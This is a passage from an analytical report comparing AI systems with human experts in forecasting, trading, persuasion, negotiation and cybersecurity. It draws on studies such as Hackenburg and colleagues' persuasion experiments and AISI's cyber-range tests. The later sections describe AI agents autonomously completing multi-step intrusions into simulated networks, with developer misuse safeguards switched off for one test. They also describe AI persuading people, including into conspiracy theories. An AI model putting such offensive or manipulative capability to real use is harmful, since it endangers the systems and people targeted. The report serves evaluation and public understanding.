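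It is hard to tell from the forecasts alone which systems are copying the market price. Several leading entries are within half a percentage point of the market on 40–67% of questions, but on about half of all market questions the price is within five points of 0% or 100%, where any sensible forecaster would be close to it. The benchmark's own basic models provide clearer evidence, scoring 51.5 without the price, barely better than always answering 50%, and 68.1 with it. They lacked the leading systems' tools, so it is not surprising that they had little information about current events, but they would have scored higher still by repeating the price unchanged.

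Good Judgment also cites a *Financial Times* test on the US Federal Reserve's interest-rate decisions since November 2024. An AI system did as well as the market, but according to its explanations, it relied heavily on market data. Superforecasters did better than both. Before the September 2025 meeting, they gave a rate cut a 100% chance, while the market-implied chance was in the low 90s. However, the Fed makes only about eight such decisions a year, and forecasters who habitually say 100% score well only until an outcome surprises them.

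For an investor, the standard that matters is the market price, which AI has not clearly beaten on ForecastBench. The price matters less as a standard when comparing AI with people, because the superforecasters had it too.

### How much error can anyone remove?

Two seasons of near-zero scores on FutureEval fit Narayanan and Kapoor's view that trained people are already close to the irreducible error. They also fit the view that AI is overtaking people and will keep improving. The change between the two seasons was too small to favour either view.

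Daniel Reeves, who writes the newsletter AGI Friday, expects AI to become only slightly better than the best human forecasters. He limits this claim to the next couple of years, before any superintelligence. In 2010 he and his colleagues compared prediction markets with simple statistical models on American football, baseball and cinema takings. The markets' root mean squared error, a measure of the typical size of errors, was only about 3% lower than the models' in sport and 6% lower for films. In *Contra Scott Alexander on AI Superforecasting* he compares most predictions to forecasting next month's weather. He expects AI to become vastly better than people at most things, and thinks that failing to do so at forecasting would mean no more than failing to beat them at Candy Land, a children's board game that involves no skill.

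Scott Alexander gives about a 70% chance that AI will far surpass the best human forecasters. He argues in Astral Codex Ten that sport is a poor guide because leagues make it unpredictable on purpose, using salary caps and equal numbers on each side. He also thinks the 3% figure understates how good the markets are. In football, switching from the simple model to a market reduced the error half as much as learning the teams' past results did, which is a lot for a game that is meant to be close.

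Reeves and his colleagues had partly anticipated this by looking separately at games between a winning team and a losing one, where more information should help most. The simple model's error was 13.5 points and the best market's was 13.0, so the market's advantage was still small.

Alexander's comparison with geopolitics is stronger. In sport, markets beat a forecaster who always says 50% by 0.04 Brier points, where that forecaster scores 0.25. On Metaculus, where Alexander says most questions are geopolitical, the professionals' margin is 0.13. Some of that margin comes from the choice of questions, because about 70% resolve "no" and someone who always said 30% would gain 0.04 without knowing anything about the events. The remaining 0.09 is still more than twice the gain in sport, so Reeves's percentages probably don't apply to geopolitics. But this doesn't show that AI has room to improve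 on the professionals, because the margin measures only how far they already beat guesswork.

Alexander estimates the remaining room using a scale on which GPT-4 scores 0, Metaculus's professionals 35 and perfect foresight 100. He puts Samotsvety, a small team of star forecasters, at 40–50. He then supposes that the best possible AI would exceed the best people by as much as some earlier advance, and calculates the probability it would assign to an event that does happen when the market puts that event at 50%.

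| Assumed size of the AI's advantage | Highest score | Average forecast for an event that happens |
|---|---|---|
| As large as the markets' advantage over simple models in Reeves's study | 56 | 54% |
| As large as Samotsvety's advantage over professional forecasters | 65 | 56% |
| As large as the gap between perfect chess and the best human chess | 85 | 62% |

The first row relies on sport and films, which Alexander himself argues are poor guides to geopolitics. The second row adds Samotsvety's 15-point lead over the professionals to its score of 50, which comes from the team's own published record. Alexander calls that record something of an advertisement, and a reviewer told him that 40 was more realistic. With a score of 40, the lead is 5 points and the maximum is 45, below the 50 Samotsvety claims.

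The chess row is the least convincing. Alexander assumes that the best players are three pawns short of perfect play and treats this as three times Samotsvety's lead. That would put the maximum at 95 if Samotsvety is at 50, or 55 if it is at 40, and he does not explain how he reached 85. Chess also involves no chance, so the distance to perfect play can't be used to estimate how much of politics is random. Alexander says he did some of the calculations on the back of a napkin with AI help, and he presents them only as a rough guide.

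His range of 54–62% is nevertheless larger than it sounds. Suppose a forecaster is well calibrated, so that events it rates 64% likely happen 64% of the time. On questions where the market price is 50%, it forecasts 64% for half and 36% for the other half. Its average forecast for the events that happen is then 0.64 × 0.64 + 0.36 × 0.36, or about 54%. So even in the lowest row of the table, an AI could differ from the market by 14 points on a typical question and be right to do so. Buying at 50 cents when the contract is worth 64 would return 28% on average. The highest row corresponds to forecasts of about 75% and 25%.

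The superforecasters' results on ForecastBench are more direct evidence that market forecasts can be improved on. Their squared error was 17% lower than the market's, which makes their root mean squared error about 9% lower. That is a bigger improvement than Reeves found between simple models and markets. Because there were only 57 questions, the true reduction in squared error could be anywhere from about 2% to 35%.

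EconoTimes' *Study Finds Collective Forecasts Tracked Outcomes Across 12 Domains* reports an analysis of about a million questions on four forecasting platforms. The platforms' probabilities generally matched how often events happened, but they were systematically wrong in some of the areas that matter most. A better forecaster could remove those biases. There may also be room for improvement in the other areas, since even perfectly calibrated forecasts can be uninformative, as when someone gives every horse in a ten-horse race a 10% chance.

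Forecasters can therefore probably beat the market price on some questions, and the best people seem to do so already. Nobody has measured how much better than them a forecaster could do.

### Trading for money

The losses in public trading contests seem to be evidence against AI's ability to trade. Business Standard describes Alpha Arena, in which the start-up Nof1 ran four two-week contests under different rules. In each, eight leading models got $10,000 apiece to trade US technology shares. Overall the models lost about a third of the money, and only 6 of the 32 results were profitable. Jay Azhang, Nof1's founder, says the models mistime trades, bet the wrong amounts and give the wrong weight to information such as analysts' ratings.

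They also trade too often. In the contest where Grok 4.20 got the best result of all, it made 158 trades, while Alibaba's Qwen made 1,418. If each trade involved a tenth of the account and cost 0.1% of the amount traded, trading costs would have used up about 14% of Qwen's money and less than 2% of Grok's.

No people traded alongside the models, so Alpha Arena can't show that people are better. Most professionally managed funds do worse than the market too. Two weeks is also a short time, and one of the four contests required the models to trade with a lot of borrowed money. Azhang thinks models need specialised software and data to have a chance, much as the best forecasting bots do.

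Profits on Kalshi suggest the opposite. Theo Summer, co-founder of Preseen, used AI tools to turn $35 into about $1.9 million in seven months, according to Hürriyet Daily News' *Startups are betting on AI to predict the future*. Hindustan Times calls this the sixth-best return in Kalshi's history. FutureSearch, another start-up, gained 6% on $100,000 between June and September.

Reporters hear about trading bots that make money but rarely about those that lose it all, so the known results are skewed toward winners. If market prices were fair and a trader had no special knowledge, the chance of turning $35 into $1.94 million would be at most 35 divided by 1.94 million, or about 1 in 55,000. Kalshi and its rival Polymarket have millions of users, so dozens would get that rich by luck if they all kept staking everything they had won, but few people bet like that. Preseen's AI has also done well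 in tournaments, where a lucky bet can't multiply. Skill is therefore the likelier explanation, though luck probably made the profit larger.

The same problem affects the trading contests. The blogger Jim Moran tracked 11 of them, and at least one model made money in each. But if eight models traded by tossing coins, at least one would finish ahead 99.6% of the time. The median model, which is a better guide, made a profit in only two of the 11.

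A trading bot's profits, even when they come from skill, don't show that it has better judgement than the best human forecasters. A forecast from human superforecasters can cost more than $10,000 and take a week, while FutureSearch produces one in about ten minutes for a few dollars. A bot can therefore check hundreds of markets a week and bet on the few that are clearly mispriced. A person might spot the same mistakes but would not have time to check so many markets.

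Such profits shrink as rivals copy the method. Suppose a bot estimates that a contract priced at 50 cents is worth 60. Its own purchases push the price up, so it pays perhaps 55 cents on average. Then a second bot with the same method starts buying a minute earlier, and the price is already 58 cents when the first bot buys. After fees, the trade may no longer be worth making, even though the event is no harder to predict than before. The trader who had started with $35 told Alexander that he couldn't repeat the feat, because his AI had already taken most of the easy money and people with similar systems were competing for the rest. Preseen's other founder, Veniamin Veselovsky, expects AI to dominate these markets soon, leaving little for ordinary traders without expensive tools. Those traders could be driven out even if AI never forecasts much better than the best people.

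Developers can't easily find out in advance whether a trading method works. Traders normally test a method on old prices, but a language model tested on March 2020 has already been trained on reports that shares crashed. Forecasting start-ups get round this by giving a bot only the information available before an event and rerunning it with different instructions. A person can't forget an outcome and try again, so these reruns give AI some of the repeated practice it gets from games. The test is fair only for events that happened after the model's training data end.

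Alexander Izydorczyk, a former head of data science at the hedge fund Coatue, says that none of the AI trading bots he tracks has shown a lasting advantage. He also thinks outsiders won't hear about the first ones that do, because their owners will have strong reasons to keep quiet. The public record therefore leaves out successes that firms hide, as well as failures by people who advertise their profits. A better test would be to choose the systems in advance, give each the same amount of money, and publish the results of every account after a year, including any that lost everything.

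## Persuasion and negotiation: can AI move people more than experts do?

Persuasion has no measure as undisputed as a trader's profit, so researchers usually ask people how far they agree with a statement, have someone argue with them, and ask again. *AI Systems Out-Persuade Expert Humans* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) provides the best evidence on whether AI does this better than experts. The researchers, mostly from Oxford University and the UK government's AI Security Institute, published their first results in June 2026. They ran four experiments, with 18,978 conversations and 6,923 listeners, and registered their main analyses in advance, which made it harder to pick the most favorable one afterwards.

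### AI against debaters and canvassers

In the first three experiments, each listener scored a proposal from 0 to 100, such as keeping the monarchy or raising the state pension age. The listener then had a text chat, typically for 14 minutes, with a person or an AI system that argued for the proposal, and scored it again. Nobody told the listeners which they were talking to. Other listeners chatted with an AI about something neutral, and the researchers measured every effect relative to that group. The AI systems were general models such as Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4, instructed to persuade by giving information.

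| Human persuaders | Number | Points by which they moved listeners | AI's lead in points (95% confidence interval) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary people | 132 | 4.7 | 8.2 (6.7 to 9.7) |
| Professional canvassers | 19 | 6.9 | 5.9 (4.3 to 7.5) |
| Winners of a persuasion tournament | 87 | 7.2 | 5.6 (4.1 to 7.1) |
| Elite debaters | 56 | 8.3 | 4.6 (3.1 to 6.1) |
| Elite debaters after coaching | 43 | 9.7 | 4.1 (2.5 to 5.7) |

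The tournament had four rounds and 1,154 entrants. The canvassers worked for a fundraising firm and had typically held about 10,000 such conversations. Every debater had reached at least the semi-finals of a major international competition, and four were world champions. The debaters chose the proposals and did about eight hours of paid research. They competed for a top prize of £1,000 and earned a bonus for each conversation based on how well they did relative to the AI.

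AI was still more persuasive than the debaters. A listener who would have rated a proposal 50 after a neutral chat would rate it about 58 after talking to a debater and 63 after talking to an AI. AI led on all ten proposals, by 3.0 to 9.6 points, and its lead was larger among listeners who started out less favourable.

Hackenburg and colleagues found little sign that these averages hid exceptional individuals. Of the 275 persuaders in the first two experiments, the best, a coached debater, had an estimated effect 4.0 points below the AI average. However, each debater held only about 18 conversations in the first experiment, too few to distinguish exceptional skill from luck, so the statistical model pulls each person's estimate towards the group average. Without that adjustment, three of 318 estimates were significantly above AI's, fewer than chance alone could produce. The experiments therefore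 show that AI is more persuasive than typical experts in a typed conversation, and probably more persuasive than the best individuals too.

However, this was a ranked competition by the definitions used earlier. The debaters and the AI never argued with each other or for opposite sides in front of the same listener, so neither had to answer a rival. *A superpersuasive autonomous policy debating system* (Roush, Gonier and colleagues, 2025) describes an AI system that can take part in a full debate between two teams, where each side rebuts the other. Expert debate coaches preferred the arguments and evidence it prepared, but that does not show that it can beat champion debaters.

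### Skill or speed?

In the second experiment, 43 of the debaters came back for eight hours of coaching with a tool built around the AI that had beaten them. They could practise against it, read its instructions, see how much each of their conversations had moved the listener, and see what the AI would have written at any point. Afterwards they wrote 19% more words per message and made 54% more checkable claims per conversation. Their persuasive effect rose by about 1 point, which could easily be due to chance.

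The researchers also slowed the AI down and shortened its replies to roughly match human debaters. In the first experiment, debaters took about 95 seconds to write a 54-word reply, while the AI wrote 294 words in less than a second. The slowed AI waited about 92 seconds and wrote about 51 words. Its lead over the coached debaters disappeared, with an estimated difference of 0.0 points, plus or minus about 1.7.

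Hackenburg and colleagues conclude that AI persuades better because it delivers more information in the time available. The unrestricted AI made about 37 checkable claims per conversation, and the slowed one made about 12. Across all the human and AI groups, the average number of claims predicted almost 90% of the variation in persuasive effect. Listeners' ratings are consistent with this explanation. Slowing the AI lowered their ratings of its arguments and of how much they had learned by about 12 points each, but lowered their enjoyment and sense of being understood by only half as much.

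This evidence is good but incomplete, because the restriction changed length and speed together and can't show which mattered more. Longer messages also contain more of everything, not just facts. And more text doesn't always help. Petrova (2026), in *How generative artificial intelligence is upending theories of political persuasion*, reports research in which long conversations with a bot worked no better than a single basic argument. In Hackenburg's experiments, three times as many claims made the AI only about 1.4 times as persuasive.

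The tie also doesn't prove that AI and the debaters have equal skill. The slowed AI was still instructed to persuade with information, which may be a poor strategy when it can write only 51 words at a time. An AI with a strategy better suited to short messages might have won. The format also put the debaters at a disadvantage, because competitive debating is spoken and they had to type. They could not paste in prepared paragraphs or start typing while they waited for a reply. They wrote about 34 words a minute, whereas people speak at roughly 150, so a debater could have said about 240 words in the same 95 seconds.

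The distinction between skill and speed hardly matters to a campaign that wants to change minds by text, because the campaign can use AI at full speed and no person can learn to write 294 words in a second. The distinction matters more for predicting where AI will lead next. If the advantage comes from volume, it should be smaller where listeners can take in only a limited amount, as in a spoken conversation or a short television interview. Human persuaders should also be able to copy it easily by having an AI draft their messages.

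### Donations and petitions

Listeners can agree with a proposal without giving anything up, so in the fourth experiment Hackenburg and colleagues gave each listener a £1 bonus and the chance to donate any part of it to Save the Children. The human persuaders were 18 canvassers from AppcoUK, a firm that had raised £824,297 for the charity between 2016 and 2023. The AI was Claude Opus 4.6, instructed to explain what a donation would achieve.

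In the figures published in June, the AI raised the average donation by 17.2 pence relative to a neutral chat, while the canvassers, who again had to type, raised it by 6.4 pence. The claim that AI was nearly three times as effective comes from these figures. That ratio is much less certain than it sounds, because the canvassers' true effect could be anywhere from almost nothing to 12.8 pence. The difference between the two effects is more certain, at between 6.4 and 15.1 pence.

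Speed may not explain this result. Several of the same researchers had already studied people's actions as well as their opinions, in experiments with 14,779 British adults. In *Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions* (Hackenburg, Hewitt and colleagues, 2026), AI systems tried to get people to sign real petitions by entering their name and email address on a separate website. In the larger of two experiments, talking with the AI raised the share who signed by 19.7 percentage points.

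The AI used one of eight strategies. Giving information about the issue was among the best strategies for changing opinions but the worst for getting signatures, which it raised by 16.2 points. Letting the AI combine all the strategies raised signatures by 23.7 points. Across the strategies and models, changing people's opinions did not correlate significantly with getting them to sign. Opinions changed mainly among people who had not supported the petition, while the extra signatures came mainly from people who already did.

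A system that wins arguments is therefore not necessarily the best at getting people to vote. AI did well at both, but no canvassers took part in the petition experiments, so the donation test is the only one of these comparisons in which AI beat experts at getting people to act. Drawing on the petition results, the researchers instructed the AI in that test to describe the effect of a gift rather than list facts about the issue. Listeners still rated the AI above the canvassers on all seven persuasive techniques the researchers asked about, including emotional appeal.

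### How long the effect lasts

In September 2026 Hackenburg and colleagues surveyed their listeners again, typically ten months after the first two experiments and about five months after the others. The effects had shrunk substantially for both AI and human persuaders, and the researchers could no longer detect any effect on donations. They had not preregistered this follow-up, but its results agree with other evidence that opinions drift back.

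In *A Framework to Assess the Persuasion Risks Large Language Model Chatbots Pose*, Chen, Kalla and colleagues (2025) compared a chatbot with a three-minute video of a teacher arguing that illegal immigrants should be eligible for lower college fees. The two were about equally persuasive, and each kept a little under 60% of its effect after five weeks. This decline matters less to a campaign that contacts voters in the week before an election than to one that hopes to change what a country believes. Repeated conversations might make the effects last, but neither study tested this.

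### People who can walk away

The people in these experiments were paid to take part. Ordinary voters can ignore a message, and in most elections they also hear from the other side. To measure how often people ignore a message, Chen and colleagues ran advertisements on Meta's social networks that offered people $1 to talk to a political chatbot. Of the 8,253 people who saw an advertisement, 73 (about 0.9%) wrote at least two messages to the chatbot.

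The researchers then estimated that a chatbot would cost $48–74 per persuaded voter, compared with $100 for video advertisements. This comparison depends heavily on how much of an advertisement's effect remains at home, where people pay less attention than in a survey. Chen and colleagues asked 12 experts to estimate this and used the lowest answer, 1%, but assumed that the chatbot would keep all of its effect. With the median answer, 14%, an advertisement would cost about $7 per persuaded voter, far less than the chatbot.

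Chatbots have improved since Chen's study, which tested Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Claude 3.7 Sonnet and found that the second did no better than ordinary campaign advertisements of 30 to 60 seconds. *Benchmarking Political Persuasion Risks Across Frontier Large Language Models* (2026) found that seven newer models moved opinions more than campaign advertisements did. Chatbots can also persuade people during a real campaign. According to Scimex's *Can AI chatbots be used to influence voters?*, researchers tested one on volunteers during national elections in the United States, Canada and Poland, and it seemed particularly effective with people who opposed its candidate. However, these improvements are in persuading people who are already listening.

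American campaigns began using such systems before the 2026 midterm elections, usually to answer people who reply to a text message. In *Some are raising ethical concerns about political text messages using AI*, Javaid (2026) quotes a partner at Vector Political, a supplier, who says the company sent 2.5 million texts and had 20,000 to 30,000 conversations. That is about one conversation for every hundred texts, close to the rate in Chen's test. The figures come from a company that sells the service, and they don't show whether any votes changed. Wisconsin Public Radio reports that an AI assistant texted voters identified as undecided to help Chris Taylor, a candidate for Wisconsin's Supreme Court. She won, but one election result can't show whether the assistant helped.

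Ordinary campaign texts have small effects. Northeastern Global News' *Political texts can boost voter turnout but only slightly study finds* describes an experiment in which they raised turnout in the 2018 midterms by 0.25 percentage points. An AI that can answer questions might do better, but only if people ask it questions.

Ben Tappin, a co-author of Hackenburg's study, argues in *For Digital Mass Persuasion, Exposure Matters More Than Persuasiveness* that reach usually matters more than skill. Widely seen content often reaches tens or hundreds of times as many people as typical content, but the most persuasive messages are rarely ten times as persuasive as average ones. If 1% of the people a campaign contacts agree to talk, an elite debater who moves each of them by 8.3 points changes average opinion among everyone contacted by 0.08 points. An AI that moves each of them by 12.9 points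 changes it by 0.13. If 2% agreed to talk, the debater would change it by 0.17 points, more than the AI does with 1%.

Nyhan, Pan, Siegel and Velez are also sceptical. In *Easy to Produce, Hard to Persuade* (2026), they expect that most people will keep consuming little political news and that lasting changes in public opinion will remain difficult to achieve at scale. The psychologist Tom Stafford, quoted in Techdirt's *AI Systems Out-Persuade Expert Humans, Including Professional Canvassers And World Championship Debaters* (2026), adds that people can refuse to engage. He finds it reassuring that AI persuades with facts, because it can then persuade people only of what the evidence can support. But that limit is looser than he suggests, since Hackenburg and colleagues found that some models were much less accurate than the human persuaders, and they cite research in which AI talked people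 into conspiracy theories.

The sceptics' strongest point is about reach, which could change quickly. Chatbots from six companies already had an estimated 121 million daily users in March 2025, according to Chen and colleagues. A company that made its assistant favour one side would not have to pay to reach its users. But users might notice and leave, and rivals might offer assistants that favoured the other side. No experiment has yet measured the effect of two AI systems competing to persuade the same person over weeks.

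Three other conditions remain untested, because all four of Hackenburg's experiments took place in writing, between strangers, and with little at stake. A friend or a family doctor has a reputation that no stranger can match, and a persuader in the room can notice when a listener is losing patience. The experiments also don't settle Narayanan and Kapoor's prediction about persuading people to act against their own interest, since a listener could lose at most £1.

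### Bargaining with AI

Negotiation is harder to score than persuasion, because a good deal for one side need not be a bad deal for the other. *Imperfectly Cooperative Human-AI Interactions* (2026) includes a negotiation between an AI hiring manager and a human job candidate. The manager gets 6,000 points for a salary of $100,000, 3,000 for $110,000 and none for $120,000. It also gets 2,400 points if the candidate starts on 1 August and none if the candidate starts on 1 June. The manager therefore prefers $100,000 with a June start (6,000 points) to $110,000 with an August start (5,400 points). A candidate who badly wanted to start in June might prefer that deal too. A good negotiator has to find such trades as well as win a large share of the gains.

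*Strategic Tradeoffs Between Humans and AI in Multi-Agent Bargaining* (2025) had people bargain for real money rather than points. It recruited 216 Americans online and put them in groups of three to trade coloured chips that were worth different amounts to different players. Each person played two games and kept the profit from one of them. With a $4 base payment, the average payout was $12.24. Language models then played games with the same starting chips.

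But people played only against people, and language models only against language models. We can therefore compare how much value each kind of group creates, but we can't tell who would win a mixed game. Suppose two players must agree on how to divide $10 or get nothing. A soft player asks for $5 but will accept $3, while a hard player insists on $7. Two soft players get $5 each, and two hard players get nothing. The soft player looks better if we test each type only against itself, but when the two types meet, the hard player gets $7 and the soft one gets $3.

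Another reason results between AI systems may not carry over to people is that negotiations may work differently depending on who takes part. *Personality engineering with AI agents* (2026), a paper on research methods, cites some studies that found negotiations work in much the same way between people, between AI systems, and between a person and an AI, and others that found important differences. A friendly tone, for example, might win concessions from a person who trusts the speaker but not from one who knows that a company programmed the speaker to use it.

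In *Choose Your Agent*, Zhu, Thain and colleagues (2026) had groups of three people play bargaining games with help from AI. The AI acted as an adviser, a coach that commented on offers the player had drafted, or a delegate, and each group played with all three in random order. The study is useful for deciding how to use AI and for building a baseline of people with AI tools, but it didn't test AI against expert negotiators.

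The best-trained human baseline among these experiments is in *PieArena* (2026), which ranks AI systems in realistic negotiations. Its human participants had taken a semester of MBA-level negotiation teaching and received further instruction just before the test. They earned course credit for taking part and had to write an analysis of their strategy and performance. Those who reached a deal could also win $200 in a lottery. These stakes are modest, but *PieArena* cites a review of 74 experiments in which larger payments did not substantially change how people bargained on average, and argues that training matters more.

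Even so, a semester of teaching is not equivalent to a career in negotiation, and no one seems to have published a test with real stakes against people who negotiate mergers, union contracts or ceasefires for a living. The board game Diplomacy comes closer to a test against experienced opponents, but its players bargain only over positions in a game. The evidence therefore doesn't establish that AI negotiates as well as the best people, let alone better.

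*PieArena* also allowed each student only one deal, which leaves out much of what makes negotiation adversarial. Companies are starting to use AI agents in procurement, where a supplier may deal with the same agent every month. The supplier can try a slightly higher price each time, record which offers the agent accepts, and share the results with other suppliers. An agent that does well in single encounters could do much worse against people who have studied it, as KataGo did.

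## Cybersecurity: results from competitions, test ranges and live systems

Hacking is easier to score than bargaining, because an intruder either gets the secret file or doesn't. Researchers have tested AI in hacking competitions, on simulated networks and on real systems. Competitions provide the best human baselines, but they mostly consist of puzzles that nobody is defending. Breaking into a simulated network takes a long chain of steps, as a real attack does, but so far these networks have had no security staff to interrupt the attacker. Tests on real systems are the most realistic, but nobody knows how many flaws those systems contain, so we can't tell how many an attacker missed.

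### Hacking competitions

In a capture-the-flag competition, teams race to solve security puzzles. Each puzzle hides a piece of text, the flag, that proves a team has solved it. Contestants know that each puzzle has a solution, whereas a real attacker may be looking for a vulnerability that doesn't exist. Capture-the-flag is a ranked competition unless the teams also attack each other.

*GPT-5 at CTFs* (Reworr, Petrov and Volkov, 2025) describes one of the harder puzzles, in which contestants had to recover a secret key of 21,481 ones and zeros from 19 signed messages. Random noise disguised each digit but flipped it only 42% of the time, and flipping it half the time would have hidden it completely. The messages gave 760 noisy readings of every digit, so a zero would read as a one about 319 times, and a one would read as a one about 441 times. Chance typically shifts these totals by only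 about 14, so counting the readings reveals the key.

GPT-5 solved this puzzle in 35 minutes. Only 32 of 368 teams solved it, the fastest in 25 minutes. Their median time was almost six hours, but the researchers timed teams from the puzzle's release, so the median includes time spent on other puzzles.

The three researchers work with Palisade Research, a non-profit that had tested autonomous AI agents in two contests earlier in 2025. In the first, according to The Decoder's *AI agents outperform human teams in hacking competitions*, four agents each solved 19 of the 20 puzzles, and the best agent finished in the top 5%. Hack The Box, which organised the contest, says that these puzzles were easy and that people did far better on the final, multi-step ones, according to Help Net Security's *HTB AI Range benchmarks the safety and limits of autonomous security agents* (2025). But the four best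 agents missed only one puzzle each, so none of them can have failed more than one multi-step puzzle.

The second contest had 62 harder puzzles and nearly 18,000 human players. The best agent solved 20 puzzles and came 859th. Palisade says the agent beat about 90% of the human teams, but it was only in the top 21% of active teams. Many puzzles required an agent to interact with another computer, which most agents were not designed to do.

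GPT-5 did better later that year. Reworr and colleagues pasted puzzles into ChatGPT or gave them to Codex, OpenAI's coding tool, and sometimes showed the model an error message so that it could correct its answer. GPT-5 came 25th of 368 teams in one contest, 49th of 474 in another and 43rd of 518 in a third. In the first contest it finished between the teams ranked third and seventh in the world. This may not show parity with the world's best, because the team ranked third would not normally finish 24th, so that team may not have been at full strength.

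Hack The Box ran a larger comparison, called NeuroGrid, in November 2025. The best human team solved all 36 puzzles and the best AI team solved 32 (Pogorelec, 2026, *The best human hacking team still out-solved the best AI team*). People supervised the AI teams, so the competition compared people with AI to people without it. Across the whole field, the AI teams solved puzzles at 3.2 times the rate of the human teams, but among the top 5% the ratio was 1.69. The best AI teams worked three to four times as fast as the best human ones.

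These figures come from a company that sells security training and tests, and they are less informative than they look. Help Net Security's *What happens when AI teams compete against human hackers* (2026) reports that 958 human teams and 120 AI teams attempted a puzzle. Because there were eight times as many human teams, the best team would have been human 89% of the time even if the two kinds of team had been equally good. The ratio of 3.2 is also hard to interpret, because people who build an AI agent for a contest may be more skilled or more committed than the average entrant. The AI systems were already nine months old when the comparison made headlines in August 2026.

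AI working alone was still behind the best teams in the first half of 2026. *CTFs in the AI Era* (2026), by the security consultancy Include Security, judged in April that AI could not solve most puzzles in the hardest contests by itself. In those contests a puzzle is worth fewer points as more teams solve it, so teams win by solving the ones AI can't. In July an autonomous agent came 18th in the general division of the final of Codegate, a leading contest in Seoul (유, 2026, *해킹대회 첫 출전한 'AI해커' 성적표 18위···사람 넘기엔 아직*). According to The Korea Times' *Mind against machine* (2026), the agent had to find flaws and fix them at the same time. This result is weak evidence about the strongest models released since then.

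The human teams at Codegate were using AI too, and 유 reports that combining several models well helped decide the winner. In August the final of the DEF CON contest in Las Vegas, probably the most prestigious in hacking, also allowed unrestricted use of AI. It was fully adversarial, as its 12 teams attacked each other's systems while defending their own. 이 reports in *韓 화이트해커, 데프콘 CTF 34에서 2위·3위 달성…2022년 이후 최고 성적 기록* that the organisers had penalised teams for solving puzzles with AI alone in the qualifying round, where 686 teams competed. Korean teams came second and third in the final. The result shows how well people do with AI, but not how well either would do alone.

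The same is true of a separate car-hacking contest at DEF CON. The security company AUTOCRYPT (2026) announced that its staff had won it, ahead of 82 other teams, by having several AI agents look for flaws at once while people reviewed the findings. Pogorelec reports that 17 of the top 25 teams in a 2026 Hack The Box event had registered AI agents. LakeCTF's *The no-LLM policy* bans all language models, including those that complete lines of code, from a contest at the Swiss university EPFL, because the organisers think the best way to win is now to improve one's AI agents. Unaided human teams may soon be hard to find outside contests that ban AI.

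### Simulated networks

The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) measures AI models' time horizons on hacking tasks, meaning how long a human expert would need for tasks that a model completes 80% of the time. AISI estimates the expert time for each task, and has timed experts on just over a third of them. Its *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* gives a time horizon of 16 minutes for Claude Sonnet 4.5.

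In November 2025 AISI estimated that the best models' time horizon was doubling every eight months. By February 2026 its estimate had fallen to 4.7 months, which raises the implied growth from almost threefold to almost sixfold a year. Leaving out any one model keeps the February estimate between 4.1 and 5.0 months.

Two later models, Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview and OpenAI's GPT-5.5, were well above even the faster trend. At 4.7 months per doubling, going from 16 minutes to eight hours would take about 23 months. By May 2026, eight months after Sonnet 4.5 came out, Mythos Preview was completing all six of AISI's tasks of eight hours or more on every attempt. AISI limited each model to 2.5 million tokens (the pieces of text that a model reads and writes), and says that without the limit, success rates are too high to calculate a time horizon. But six tasks are a small sample, and AISI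 had timed only a few people on them. An eight-hour horizon also doesn't show that AI is better than an expert who needs eight hours for the same task.

AISI also builds simulated networks, called cyber ranges, to test whether AI can carry out a whole attack. One of them, The Last Ones, is a corporate network that takes 32 steps to break into fully, starting from initial access. The Decoder's *GPT-5.5 matches Claude Mythos in cyber attack tests* reports AISI's view that the ability to carry out such attacks is increasingly a by-product of general progress in programming and autonomy. This supports the argument that developers won't have to build a separate system for each contest.

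In December 2026 AISI published results for Zero Energy, a harder range that imitates a company doing sensitive research. Its designers strengthened its security and did not plant a way in. They spent five months on it, and an AI system solved it the first time they used it, according to The Jakarta Post's *OpenAI models crack 'hardest' UK cybersecurity test* (2026). The results below come from AISI and Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026).

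| Range | Model | Complete solutions |
|---|---|---|
| The Last Ones | GPT-5.5 | 3 of 10 attempts |
| The Last Ones | Claude Mythos Preview (newer version) | 6 of 10 attempts |
| Cooling Tower | Claude Mythos Preview (newer version) | 3 of 10 attempts |
| Zero Energy | GPT-5.6 Sol | None |
| Zero Energy | GPT-6 Astra | Every completed run |
| Zero Energy | GPT-6.2 Astra | Every completed run |

To solve a 32-step range 60% of the time with only one try at each step, a model would need a 98.4% chance of success at each. It can retry failed steps, so the true figure may be lower, but accumulated mistakes no longer prevent AI from completing long attacks as they once did. The difference between Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 on The Last Ones could easily be chance.

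GPT-6.2 Astra's median run on the Zero Energy range took 15.4 hours and cost $168, or about $11 an hour, compared with 42.6 hours and $429 for GPT-6 Astra. The Jakarta Post reports a time of just over five hours for GPT-6.2 Astra, which may have been its fastest run. These results show that AI can do difficult work cheaply, but they don't show that it outperforms the best human attackers, because no human team seems to have published a time for this range.

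The test was easier than a real attack in some ways. Zero Energy had automatic protection on its computers, but no person or AI system responded to signs of an intrusion. One Windows security feature was off for technical reasons, the software lacked the latest fixes, and a network configuration mistake gave the models a better starting position than AISI intended. OpenAI's safeguards against misuse were also off. But the test may also understate the danger. AISI expects that larger budgets, better supporting software or a human guide could improve the results. Peter Haigh of the UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) thinks the simulated network may be more secure than many real ones, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *UK Security Agencies Warn of Major Shift in AI's Offensive Capabilities*.

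### Real systems

Organisations pay professional testers to break into their systems and report the flaws. In December 2025 a Stanford-led team published *Comparing AI Agents to Cybersecurity Professionals in Real-World Penetration Testing*, which tested ten of these professionals and several AI agents on a university network of about 8,000 computers. The team's own agent, ARTEMIS, found nine valid flaws and came second overall, ahead of nine of the professionals. One version cost $18 an hour to run, compared with $60 for a professional.

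ARTEMIS raised more false alarms than the professionals, with about 18% of its reports being wrong, and it struggled with tasks that required using a graphical interface. Existing agents did worse than most of the professionals, so the software around a model matters a lot. The ranking is weak evidence that ARTEMIS is more skilled than the professionals, because it would have come first or second 18% of the time if it and all ten professionals had been equally skilled. The university's IT staff also knew about the test and allowed activity they would normally have stopped.

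AI can also find flaws that nobody knew about. The US defence research agency DARPA ran a two-year contest for systems that find and fix flaws without human help. For the final in August 2025, the organisers planted 70 flaws in 54 million lines of code. DARPA's *AIxCC Main Stage Presentation* reports that the systems together found 54 of these and fixed 43, in 45 minutes on average. They also found 18 flaws that the organisers had not planted. According to CyberScoop, they fixed 11 of the 12 in Java programs but none of the six in C programs.

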